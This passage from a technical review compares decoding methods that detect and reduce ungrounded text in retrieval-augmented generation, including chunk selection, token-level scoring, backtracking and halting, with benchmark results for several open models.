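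A summary counts as faulty if it has even one unsupported detail, so a small gain per chunk can produce a larger gain in fully correct summaries. If a summary has five chunks with independent errors, the share of grounded chunks only has to rise from 86.7% to 89.9% for the share of fully correct summaries to rise from 49.0% to 58.6%.

### Longer and shorter chunks

Chuang and colleagues repeated the comparison with chunks of four and sixteen tokens. The table gives the percentage correct for the two detectors that did best on XSum.

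| Tokens per chunk | Lookback, XSum | Entailment, XSum | Lookback, Natural Questions | Entailment, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| 8 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| 16 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 |

All of these beat greedy decoding, though the lookback detector's gain on XSum ranged from 4.2 to 9.6 points. Four-token chunks gave it too little information on summaries, perhaps because only three of the four steps can distinguish the candidates. The entailment checker improved with chunk length on both tasks. This fits its training on complete sentences, since a sixteen-token chunk is much more likely than a shorter one to contain a whole claim.

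Longer chunks also allow fewer choices per answer. A 64-token answer involves sixteen choices with four-token chunks but only four with sixteen-token chunks. Longer chunks are more likely to contain an error, too. If an unsupported phrase begins at 2% of tokens, about 92% of four-token chunks contain no new error, compared with 72% of sixteen-token chunks. The detector accepts or rejects each chunk as a whole, so a good sentence can be lost along with a bad ending.

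### Moving the detector to a larger model

The same team tested whether a detector trained on the 7-billion-parameter model could steer the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The larger model has 1,600 attention heads instead of 1,024, so the team again used linear regression to map between them, fitting it by running both models over text the smaller one had written. During decoding, the regression maps each candidate's 1,600 ratios to 1,024, and the original classifier scores the result.

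On XSum, greedy decoding with the larger model was 52.9% correct. The transferred detector raised this to 56.1%, and a detector trained on the larger model itself reached 57.9%. On Natural Questions, greedy decoding was 74.0% correct. A transferred detector trained on 2,499 other questions from the same dataset reached 76.4%, slightly more than the larger model's own detector, which reached 75.6%.

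Transfer failed when both the model and the task changed. Chuang reports that the larger model scored 73.7% on Natural Questions with a detector trained on the smaller model's summaries, just below its score with greedy decoding. With a detector trained on its own summaries, it scored 74.8%. A team that changes its model can therefore probably keep its old detector for a while if the task stays the same, but the detector will probably help little on a new kind of question.

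### How much an imperfect detector can gain

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of what selection can achieve. Let p be the probability that a sampled chunk is grounded, and suppose the program draws two chunks independently. Both are grounded with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. One is grounded and the other isn't with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the detector has to rank them correctly. The chance that it does is its AUROC, A, so

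P(chosen chunk is grounded) = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

If 70% of chunks are grounded and A is 0.66, close to the lookback detector's result on eight-token windows, this gives 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.66, or about 77%. A random pick would give 70% and a perfect detector 91%, so this detector gains about 7 of the 21 available points. In general, a detector captures a share of 2A − 1 of the possible gain, here 0.32, which is why an AUROC that sounds respectable can produce a modest improvement.

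By this formula, selection improves on a random pick by 2p(1 − p)(A − ½), which is largest when half the chunks are grounded. For a strong model whose chunks are grounded 98% of the time, the same detector would gain only 0.6 percentage points per choice.

With more than two candidates, AUROC alone no longer determines the result, because the winner has to beat all the others at once. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula for keeping the highest-scored of N independent candidates:

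P = N × p × E[H(Y)ᴺ⁻¹]

Y is the score of a random grounded candidate, H(y) is the probability that a random candidate of either kind scores below y, and E is the average over possible values of Y. A grounded candidate wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, and any of the N candidates can be that winner. With N = 2, the formula reduces to the one above.

Assuming that grounded and ungrounded chunks have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, separated enough to give an AUROC of 0.66, the best-scored chunk is grounded about 81% of the time with four candidates and about 85% with eight. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds about four percentage points, so each additional candidate helps less than the one before. A perfect detector would exceed 99.9% with eight candidates.

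Real detectors may do worse than the bell curves suggest, because with many candidates the result depends on the highest scores. Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct items among the top-scoring ones. If a detector gives its highest scores to one kind of ungrounded chunk, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that such a chunk is selected.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how quickly selection errors reduce the benefit of sampling many candidates. It sampled 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, without retrieved documents, and used a checker with a controlled error rate to pick one. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect checker raised accuracy to 77.2%, but accuracy was only 53.1% with 10% of the checker's verdicts flipped and 28.7% with 30% flipped. A checker that looked only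 at the answer's format scored 21.3%, no better than choosing at random. A groundedness detector that responds mostly to style or length could fail in the same way.

### When no candidate is grounded

Selection can only return a chunk that the model sampled. If all eight chunks contain an unsupported detail, even a perfect detector has to pick one of them, and Chuang and colleagues name this as the upper limit on their method. The limit looks harmless if we assume the draws are independent. If 70% of chunks are grounded, the chance that all eight are ungrounded is then 0.3⁸, or less than one in ten thousand.

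That figure is misleading because some points in a text are harder than others. Suppose that every candidate would be grounded at 60% of points, half would be at another 20%, and none would be at the remaining 20%. On average, 70% of chunks are still grounded, but the detector can affect the result only in the middle group. With two candidates and an AUROC of 0.66 in that group, the overall share of grounded choices rises from 70% to 71.6%. A perfect detector would reach 75% with two candidates and could not exceed 80% with any number of them.

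Iyengar measured the size of this effect on mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct one for 96% of them. The actual share was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. In software-repair tasks, Iyengar found that the selector's AUROC fell from 0.79 over all candidates to 0.75 among candidates for the same task. Both the candidates and the ranking therefore tend to be worse than pooled figures suggest.

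No comparable measurement exists for chunks written from retrieved documents, but a builder who has labelled continuations for the within-prompt AUROC test can make one by counting the points where no candidate is grounded. If there are many such points, the system needs different candidates, which might come from a higher temperature, a changed prompt or new documents.

Another way past the limit is to change the model's attention directly so that it writes different text. Chuang and colleagues suggested this as a possibly faster use of the lookback signal, and several teams have since developed versions of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a trained classifier to find attention maps likely to lead to unsupported text and edit them as the model writes. *COMPASS* (2025) adjusts individual heads at every token, using a running measure of how much the model relies on the supplied text.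 *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, combines attention with the model's uncertainty in a single decoding pass. These methods don't need several candidates, but they alter the model's computation, whereas selection keeps only text that the unmodified model produced.

### Scoring single tokens against the documents

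If a program chose between single tokens, it could stop an invented number before its first digit. But the score would need an input that differs between candidate tokens, and the attention pattern is the same for every candidate.

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter entailment model to judge the unfinished text itself. A fragment counts as supported if some sensible completion of it would be, so "The library reopened in" passes but "The library reopened in 2018" fails. For training, they took summaries with a marked error and labelled fragments that ended before the error as supported and fragments that included all of it as unsupported.

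At each step, the program adds each likely next token to the text so far and uses the entailment model to estimate the probability q that the result is supported. If q is below 0.5, the program adds λ × log(q/(1 − q)) to the token's score before converting scores into probabilities, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and q = 0.2, the penalty is −1.39, which cuts the token's probability relative to an unpenalised token to a quarter of what it was. Tokens with q above 0.5 keep their original scores, so the language model's own scores determine the choice between supported options.

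With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of sentences judged supported by MiniCheck, another entailment model, rose from 81.5% to 87.0% in XSum summaries and from 87.9% to 90.8% in CNN/DM summaries. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, lookahead raised the share of supported sentences in XSum summaries from 66.7% to 70.9%, while scoring the fragment itself raised it to 74.8%. Harary and colleagues suggest that lookahead penalises good tokens when the error appears only in the trial completion.

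The entailment model is weak at detecting unsupported text very early in a sentence. On fragments covering less than a third of a sentence, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was only 27 out of 100, though an ordinary entailment model scored 4.9. This is still the best evidence that token-level selection can work with source documents, but it comes from a second model that reads text rather than from the generator's internals.

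### DESCAPE: an internal score for each token

An internal detector can also score single tokens if it takes the candidate token as an input. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, September 2026) does this with a system called DESCAPE. Its probe reads the hidden state at the current position joined to the candidate token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The hidden state is the same for all candidates, but the embeddings of "2" and "3" differ, so their scores can differ too. The paper tests DESCAPE only on closed-book answers.

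The probe does not predict whether a token is true. It estimates how strongly the token depends on a particular block of layers. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part that processes each position separately, and earlier research linked these parts in the middle layers to the recall of facts. Ryu and colleagues switched them off in seven consecutive layers and measured how much the log-probability of each candidate fell:

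δ(v) = log p(v) − log p(v with those parts switched off)

They chose the seven layers where this drop was largest for correct answers, which were layers 12 to 18 for Llama 3.1 8B. The value of δ was close to zero for words such as "the" and higher for names, numbers and answers. False tokens had unusually high values more often than other tokens. Moderate dependence on these layers therefore raises a token's score, while very high dependence lowers it.

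Running the model twice at every step would be slow, so the probe learns to estimate δ from a single run. Its training needs no human labels, because the switched-off runs supply the targets. DESCAPE then runs a beam search that keeps five partial answers and considers twelve next tokens for each. It scores a token as log p(v), minus 0.5 × (δ − 3) if δ is above 3, or plus 0.3 if δ is between 0.5 and 3.

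Suppose the model gives one country name a probability of 0.61 and another 0.30, with δ values of 5 and 2. Their log-probabilities are −0.5 and −1.2. The penalty lowers the first to −1.5 and the bonus raises the second to −0.9, so the less probable name now scores higher. In an example from the study, this adjustment changed the answer to a question about the best school test scores in Northern Europe from Finland to Estonia, the reference answer.

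The results vary widely between models. FActScore is the percentage of separate claims in a generated biography that a reference source supports. Exact match, used here for Natural Questions, is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Model | FActScore: greedy | FActScore: beam search | FActScore: DESCAPE | Exact match: greedy | Exact match: beam search | Exact match: DESCAPE |
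|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Llama's FActScore rose by 20 points, but the other two models' scores barely changed and were slightly higher with ordinary beam search. The detector may not be responsible for most of Llama's gain. In a pilot with 100 biographies, DESCAPE scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus both set to zero, and 61.6 with them turned on. The pilot used a smaller sample, so its scores are not directly comparable with the main results, but a 3.8-point effect would not explain most of the 20-point gain.

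Llama's exact match fell because its answers got longer. With DESCAPE, its average answer to a Natural Questions item grew from 12 tokens to 44, and a sentence that contains the right name doesn't exactly match the name alone. When any answer containing the reference counted as correct, DESCAPE did at least as well as greedy decoding for Llama on both short-answer datasets. Length doesn't explain Qwen's fall, since its answers stayed the same length. Beam search alone produced the same drop.

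On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DESCAPE had the best combined score for truth and informativeness on all three models. For Llama, the improvement came from informativeness, which rose from 69.9% to 78.2%, while the share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the probe's estimate of δ with the real value, computed by switching the layers off at each step, the combined score was slightly lower on all three models. This suggests that the signal itself wasn't driving the gains, since a more accurate version should then have helped.

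DESCAPE's input format is the part most worth borrowing for RAG. A builder could train a probe on the same combination of hidden state and candidate embedding, with labels for whether the token begins an unsupported phrase. The dependence signal is less clearly suited to RAG because it concerns facts that the model recalls from training. A token copied from a retrieved passage may depend on those layers much less, or in a different way. A builder would need to check the thresholds of 0.5 and 3 on text written from documents before using them to judge groundedness.

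## Going back and rewriting when the score falls

Best-of-k selection samples several candidates for every chunk, even where the model's first choice is grounded. Most of this sampling is unnecessary, and it can do harm because sampled text tends to contain more errors than greedy text. The alternative is to let the model write greedily and intervene only when a chunk scores badly. The program then discards the chunk, trims the stored keys and values back to the last accepted point, and has the model try again.

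The drawback is that the program never tries to improve on a passing score. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps a sentence that scores 0.75, even if another attempt would have scored 0.95.

### What the builder has to decide

The threshold should usually be stricter on a retry than on the first attempt. A low score suggests that the model has reached a point where it tends to invent things, so a passing score on the retry is weaker evidence than usual that the sentence is grounded. Suppose only 30% of the model's attempts at a sentence are grounded, and the detector flags 75% of ungrounded attempts and 17% of grounded ones. Out of 100 attempts, about 25 grounded and 17 or 18 ungrounded ones would pass, so the sentence the program accepts is grounded only 59% of the time. A stricter threshold that flags 90% of ungrounded attempts and a third of grounded ones raises this to 74%, but the program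 needs 3.7 attempts on average instead of 2.4.

The program also has to go back past the first invented token. In the library answer, returning to the start of the sentence removes the invented cost but also the correct reopening date.

Greedy decoding gives the same output whenever it starts from the same text, so the retry has to change something. The program can sample instead, alter the model's attention, or ban the rejected words. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) bans words in image descriptions. When the model names an object that the detector flags as doubtful, the program returns to just before the name, blocks the word and its synonyms, and resumes greedy decoding. This suits objects, which have few names. It would work less well for amounts, because a model blocked from writing "£2 million" could still write "£3 million".

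If every attempt fails, the program can keep the best-scoring one or end the answer there. Keeping it may let ungrounded text through, while ending early may leave the answer incomplete.

### Faithfulness-oriented decoding

Wu and colleagues built faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD) in 2024 on top of SynCheck, their sentence-level detector. It has a greedy stage and a search stage:

1. The model writes greedily, and SynCheck scores each sentence as the model finishes it. The program keeps sentences that score at least 0.7.
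2. At the first sentence below 0.7, the program discards that sentence and switches to a search for the rest of the answer.
3. The search keeps up to two partial answers, called beams, and samples three possible next sentences for each, so a full round has six samples.
4. The program drops every sampled sentence that scores below 0.85. Of the extended answers that remain, it keeps the two with the highest average score over all their sentences.
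5. The search stops when one of the kept answers is complete, or when no sampled sentence passes. The program returns the kept answer with the highest average.

Every sentence in the result therefore has a SynCheck score of at least 0.7. This guarantees that the sentences are grounded only to the extent that SynCheck's scores are accurate.

We can trace the algorithm using the scores Wu and colleagues published for a four-sentence answer by Llama 2 7B Chat. The question was how Republicans allocate delegates when they choose a presidential candidate. According to the retrieved passages, some states give all their delegates to the winner and others divide them in proportion to the vote.

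| What the sentence claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Republicans use a proportional method | 0.849 |
| Some states are winner-take-all and others are proportional | 0.964 |
| Allocation therefore reflects how support is spread, not just a simple majority | 0.302 |
| The answer is "proportional" | 0.827 |

FOD would keep the first two sentences, discard the third and begin its search there. It would never write the greedy fourth sentence. Suppose the three sampled replacements for the third sentence score 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60. The program drops the last one and keeps two partial answers, with average scores of 0.908 and 0.898.

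The program then samples three continuations of each of the two partial answers. Suppose only one of the six passes, and that it follows the lower-scoring partial answer, scores 0.95 and completes the text. The program returns that answer, with an average score of 0.911. With a single beam, it would have kept only the higher-scoring partial answer and found no continuation that passed.

The example also shows a weakness of the greedy stage. The opening sentence passes with a score of 0.849, although it overstates its case, since the passages describe both methods. The same sentence would have failed by 0.001 during the search. But FOD never revisits a sentence it has accepted, so the search would build on the overstatement.

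### What FOD gained and what it left out

Wu and colleagues tested FOD on six tasks: answering questions, summarising news, describing businesses from structured data, and writing three sets of biographies. In one biography set, the documents were about a different person, with the names swapped. One model split each answer into claims and another judged whether the documents supported them. The table gives averages over the six tasks. In reranking, the program samples six whole answers and keeps the one with the best average SynCheck score.

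| Method | Llama 2 7B: share grounded | Llama 2 7B: claims per answer | Mistral 7B: share grounded | Mistral 7B: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.607 | 9.8 | 0.619 | 9.7 |
| Reranking whole answers | 0.604 | 11.0 | 0.599 | 10.6 |
| Backtracking alone | 0.680 | 5.3 | 0.688 | 5.2 |
| Full FOD | 0.697 | 6.3 | 0.668 | 8.1 |

Multiplying the two measures gives a rough count of grounded and ungrounded claims per answer. For Llama, full FOD cut ungrounded claims from about 3.9 to 1.9 and grounded claims from about 5.9 to 4.4. For Mistral, ungrounded claims fell from 3.7 to 2.7 and grounded ones from 6.0 to 5.4. FOD therefore removes a larger share of ungrounded claims than of grounded ones, but it doesn't turn ungrounded claims into grounded ones overall.

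Backtracking alone ends the answer just before the first sentence that scores below 0.7. It produced most of FOD's gain in groundedness on Llama and did better than full FOD on Mistral. The search mainly restores content. By the same rough arithmetic, about 79% of the claims it restored for Llama were grounded, but only about 63% for Mistral, hardly better than the 62% from greedy decoding.

The evaluation probably makes backtracking look better than it is, because empty answers count as zero claims but are left out of the groundedness average. Backtracking alone returns an empty answer when the first sentence fails, which is likely to happen on the hard prompts. On question answering with Mistral, backtracking alone averaged 1.3 claims, compared with 7.4 for greedy decoding.

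Models drift from their documents as they write, so shorter answers could also look better. To check this, Wu and colleagues cut Llama's answers to the same number of sentences, and FOD still beat greedy decoding on every task. Its gain therefore does not come only from stopping sooner, although the missing empty answers could still give it an advantage.

The results varied a lot by task. FOD succeeded most clearly on summaries, where it raised groundedness from 0.716 to 0.770 for Llama and from 0.737 to 0.796 for Mistral, and neither model lost claims. But reranking reached 0.802 on Mistral's summaries with slightly more claims. On question answering with Llama, FOD reached 0.768 with 4.3 claims, while reranking reached 0.745 with 9.3, so many users would prefer the reranked answers.

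When Llama wrote biographies of famous people from the right documents, reranking scored 0.621, below both greedy decoding (0.766) and FOD (0.870). One likely reason is that reranking samples the whole answer, while FOD keeps the greedy text until the detector's score falls.

FOD failed outright on one task, Mistral's biographies of people from the FActScore test, where groundedness fell from 0.482 to 0.439 and the number of claims fell from 11.2 to 8.5. Backtracking alone had raised groundedness to 0.510, so the search caused the drop. On structured data, Mistral's backtracking reached a groundedness of 0.603 with 4.7 claims. Adding the search changed these to 0.440 and 13.6, almost the same as greedy decoding. A weak detector may explain the first failure, since SynCheck's AUROC for Mistral was lowest on the FActScore biographies, at 0.773. It is a less likely explanation on structured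 data, where the AUROC was 0.856.

Wu and colleagues also compared reranking methods on four of the tasks with Llama. Reranking by AlignScore, the entailment checker inside SynCheck, gave a groundedness of 0.619, and reranking by SynCheck gave 0.635. Full FOD gave 0.701. Working sentence by sentence raised groundedness more than adding internal signals to the score did. Wu and colleagues did not run FOD with AlignScore alone, which might do nearly as well.

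### Editing attention before the retry

FOD samples its replacements from the same model in the same state, so it depends on that model producing a good sentence by chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (GAME), change the model's attention before the model tries again. The model writes a chunk of eight tokens greedily, and a lookback-ratio classifier scores it. If the score is below 0.9, GAME edits the attention heads and the model rewrites the chunk.

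A head first computes a raw score sᵢ for each position i. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that sum to one. GAME adds a term before this step:

a = softmax(s + η × Δ × b)

The bias b is 1/i, where i counts from the start of the input, and η sets the strength of the edit. For each head, Δ is +1 to increase attention to the documents, −1 to decrease it, and 0 to leave the head unchanged. To find Δ, the program takes the gradient of the classifier's score c with respect to each head's average lookback ratio. It keeps only the sign of each gradient and ignores gradients smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude.

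The classifier is a logistic regression, so the gradient for a head with learned weight w is c(1 − c)w, where c is the chunk's score. Since c(1 − c) is always positive, the sign of w alone determines whether a head attends more or less to the documents, and this is the same for every chunk. The score affects only how many heads are above the cutoff.

The bias mostly affects the first few tokens of the input. With η and Δ both equal to 1, the edit multiplies the first token's weight by 2.72, the tenth's by 1.11 and the hundredth's by 1.01, before rescaling. Wang and colleagues chose this shape because attention tends to fade with distance. On XSum, 59.0% of summaries were free of unsupported content with this bias, compared with 54.3% with an equal boost to the whole context. But the first tokens of a prompt are often instructions or attention sinks, so the improvement may not come from more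 attention to the documents.

They tested GAME on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Like Chuang and colleagues, they scored summaries with GPT-4o and answers by matching them against reference answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B: greedy | Llama 2 7B: GAME | Phi-3-mini: greedy | Phi-3-mini: GAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 49.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
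| CNN/DM | 21.4 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Natural Questions | 71.2 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA | 83.8 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

On XSum, GAME cut Llama's faulty summaries from 510 to 410. The other gains were between 1.8 and 3 points, and some could be due to chance. Phi-3-mini may have gained little on XSum because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama's attention and used it for both models, so the edits may have shifted some of Phi's attention heads in the wrong direction.

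On XSum and Natural Questions, GAME came within a point of best-of-eight selection with the lookback ratio, while generating far less text.

When the program pushed every head towards the documents after a failed chunk, instead of pushing heads in separate directions, Llama scored 53.9% on XSum, a gain over greedy decoding about half the size of GAME's. Wang and colleagues also tried pushing every head all the time, with no detector, and measured the resulting summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases shared with a human-written reference.

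| Strength η | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.014 |

A mild push helped very slightly, but a strength of 5 cut single-word overlap by about two-thirds. On Natural Questions, the model wrote nonsense at strengths above 2, even with the detector.

The threshold needed tuning too. With a threshold below 0.7, nearly every chunk passed and the results matched greedy decoding. A very high threshold made the model rewrite good chunks and lowered accuracy.

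A rewritten chunk's new score may be misleading. The edit pushes the heads in the direction that raises the classifier's score, so if the program computes the new ratios from the edited attention, the score can rise without any improvement in the words. GPT-4o's judgements don't have this problem, because they depend only on the text. If no attempt reaches the threshold, GAME keeps the highest-scoring one and continues, whereas FOD would end the answer.

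### Reweighting without rewriting

GAME changes where a head looks. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, instead changed how much the head's output counts, without discarding any text. Their detector combines two measurements for each token:

risk = (weighted sum of P over selected feed-forward parts) − (weighted sum of E over selected heads)

P measures how far a feed-forward part shifts the model's next-token distribution, which Sun and colleagues treat as a sign that the model is using knowledge from training. E measures how similar the current token's hidden state is to those of the document tokens that an attention head attends to most. Most of the selected heads copy information from earlier text. When the risk passes a threshold, the program multiplies the heads' outputs by a constant above 1 and the feed-forward outputs by a constant below 1, then computes the prediction.

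Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat more often lost information its attention heads had already picked up than failed to attend to the right text. If this holds more widely, amplifying those heads would address the cause more directly than redirecting their attention. But the evidence that amplification improves answers is limited. It comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of pairs of answers from three Llama models, and Sun and colleagues conclude only that the intervention reduced errors "to a certain extent".

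### Rolling back from a probe's warning

Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding (DSVD) uses probes on the hidden states of every layer to decide when to go back. If any of the last ten tokens has an estimated error probability above 0.5, DSVD goes back ten tokens. It then runs a beam search for five continuations of 20 tokens and keeps the one with the best combination of model probability and probe score. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it only on closed-book answers.

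The ten-token window accounts for late detection. In "located in New Zealand", the word "New" isn't clearly wrong until "Zealand" follows it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.649 when it read the model's state before the answer and 0.872 when it could also read the answer. The trained detector also tended to place errors slightly after their true start, so a program that went back only to the flagged token would often keep the beginning of the mistake.

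Guo and colleagues trained the probes without human labels for each token. For every wrong answer, they computed how probable the correct answer would have been if the model had switched to it at each position. They marked the position with the highest probability as the point where the model went wrong. A RAG builder could similarly test where a grounded continuation was most probable, but would need a known grounded answer for each training prompt.

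On TruthfulQA, DSVD raised the share of truthful answers from 36.9% to 56.3% for Llama 2 7B and from 61.8% to 64.5% for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 86.3% to 85.8%. FActScore rose for all three models, by 0.7, 1.8 and 2.5 points respectively.

Most of Llama 2's gain depended on when the program went back. Its combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA was 31.9 with greedy decoding and 48.4 with DSVD. Removing the probe from the choice between continuations lowered the DSVD score only to 47.6. But when Guo and colleagues replaced the probes with a simpler trigger, which fired when the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities, the score fell to 29.2. Replacing the probes had much smaller effects on the other two models.

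Ryu and colleagues object that DSVD checks and corrects an answer with the same internal representations. If the model assigns high confidence to a false claim, the probe may miss the error, and a retry may repeat it. The objection is weaker in RAG, where the documents provide evidence from outside the model, but a probe can still fail if the model misinterprets the documents in the same way on every attempt.

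One response is to change the model's internal state on the retry. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* does this for mathematics problems, without retrieved documents. The program goes back when the hidden state at one layer abruptly changes direction and an entropy test also triggers. It then adds a precomputed vector to the model's internal state and continues generating. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 28.8% to 44.0%. Prompting the model to correct itself gave 19.8%.

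*Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) uses a second, larger model as the checker. It divides the probability the larger model gives each new token by the probability the writing model gives it. If the writing model gives a token 0.9 and the larger model gives it 0.3, the ratio is a third. When the weighted total of these ratios over a few tokens is too low, the program builds a small tree of alternatives and uses the same ratio to choose between them.

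Llama 2 7B's closed-book accuracy rose from 64.8% to 72.1% on TriviaQA and from 36.6% to 40.5% on Natural Questions when a 70-billion-parameter model checked its output. Part of the gain presumably comes from the larger model's knowledge. The main comparison doesn't include the larger model answering alone, so it's unclear how much the smaller model adds.

### Token-Guard: retries at three levels

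Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, return to answers written from supplied passages. Their January 2026 system checks tokens, then segments, then the whole answer, each with its own threshold:

- **Tokens.** A candidate's score is 0.6 times the similarity between its hidden state and the average of those already accepted, plus 0.4 times its probability. The program rejects candidates below 0.4.
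- **Segments.** The score combines the token scores, the smoothness of the changes between neighbouring hidden states, and similarity to the input. The program accepts a segment at 0.75 and discards it below 0.55. In between, it rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times.
- **Whole answers.** The program regenerates an answer that scores below 0.7, and after two failed rounds it returns "cannot answer".

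Repairing three tokens keeps more good text than discarding a sentence, but the scores are only indirectly related to groundedness. The token score is higher for text that resembles what the model has already written, and similarity to the input makes up only a fifth of the segment score. In the library answer, "costing £2 million" fits the topic and reads smoothly, so Token-Guard might well accept it.

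Zhu and colleagues measured word overlap with reference answers rather than the share of grounded claims, so their results don't show whether Token-Guard made answers more grounded. Across seven question sets, the average overlap score (F1, out of 100) rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3 8B. On RAGTruth it rose from 14.7 to 43.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that gain came from prompts written for each dataset, since Token-Guard scored 32.5 without them.

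With Llama 3.2 3B on RAGTruth, Token-Guard scored 15.7, compared with 12.1 for the plain model. Prompting the model to reason step by step, without Token-Guard, scored 32.7. Zhu and colleagues attribute Token-Guard's weak result to the dataset's long inputs.

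## Stopping the answer or declining to give one

Rewriting works only if the model can produce a grounded replacement. When it can't, a program can end the answer after the last sentence that passed the groundedness check, withhold the whole answer, or fetch more documents and continue.

Suppose a user asks when the Harbour Street library reopened. The model writes, "The Harbour Street library closed in March 2019. It reopened in June 2021 after roof repairs costing £2 million," and the detector flags the second sentence. If the program ends the answer before that sentence, the user gets only the closing date. Cutting works better for summaries and biographies, where most sentences are useful on their own. It is risky where later sentences qualify earlier ones. If an answer gives a drug's dose and the program cuts the sentence about exceptions, the user sees what looks like complete advice.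 The program should add a note that the answer is incomplete.

Withholding the answer suits questions with one short answer and tasks where a partial answer could do harm. Fetching more documents is useful when the current ones don't cover the question. For example, if they don't give the cost of a council's repairs, the council's accounts might. A new search does little if the model already has the right passage and misreads it, and a low groundedness score doesn't distinguish a misread passage from a missing one.

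If the program displays every token immediately, the user may read an invented figure before the detector flags it. The program can avoid this by holding back each sentence until the detector has scored it, but this adds a short delay.

### What refusing the whole answer discards

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested refusal as a baseline for FOD, their backtracking method. The baseline withheld an answer if SynCheck scored any of its sentences below 0.7. With Llama 2 7B Chat, the average grounded share over six tasks rose only from 0.607 to 0.613, while the number of claims per question fell from 9.8 to 3.7. Mistral 7B's grounded share rose from 0.619 to 0.633, and its claims fell from 9.7 to 4.8. On question answering, Mistral's claims fell from 7.4 to 0.9 per question, and the remaining answers were slightly less grounded than before.

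For both models, backtracking alone, which cuts the answer off before the first low-scoring sentence, left more claims than refusal did, and a larger share of them were grounded. Both methods keep the whole answer if every sentence passes. If both started from the same greedily decoded text, the improvement must have come from the openings of answers that refusal discards.

This rule would discard good text even with a perfect detector. In the question-answering test set for Llama, 9.3% of 1,453 sentences were ungrounded, and about 35% of the 150 answers contained at least one of them. (The published table labels the 35% as fully grounded answers, but its counts for other tasks make sense only if it refers to flawed ones.) Flawed answers therefore averaged about 2.6 ungrounded sentences. If they were of average length, withholding one would also remove about seven grounded sentences.

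Errors take up even less of the text when counted in tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, sampled answers from Qwen3-8B to financial questions that had to be grounded in supplied figures. On average, 2.77% of an answer's tokens were ungrounded (median 1.87%). Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers to the same question included at least one flawed answer. Refusing every answer with an error would therefore affect many questions to remove a few words from each answer.

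### Halting at a suspicious token

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter rule on closed-book answers. Its probe reads each token's hidden state near the end of the network and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail. To halt answers, the paper used a version of the probe that also adds small trainable adapters to the model.

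One experiment used a monitor that scored each token as Llama 3.3 70B answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Without monitoring, the model attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Lowering the threshold from 1.0, where the monitor never halts an answer, reduced the number of attempts and raised their accuracy.

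Multiplying the attempt rate by the accuracy shows what happened to correct and wrong answers separately. The table gives the number per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct: no monitoring | Correct: halting at 0.5 | Wrong: no monitoring | Wrong: halting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
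| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

Halting removed at least 80% of the wrong answers from every model, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues estimate that meaningfully reducing errors loses about half the correct answers, which they consider impractical where users expect both accuracy and help.

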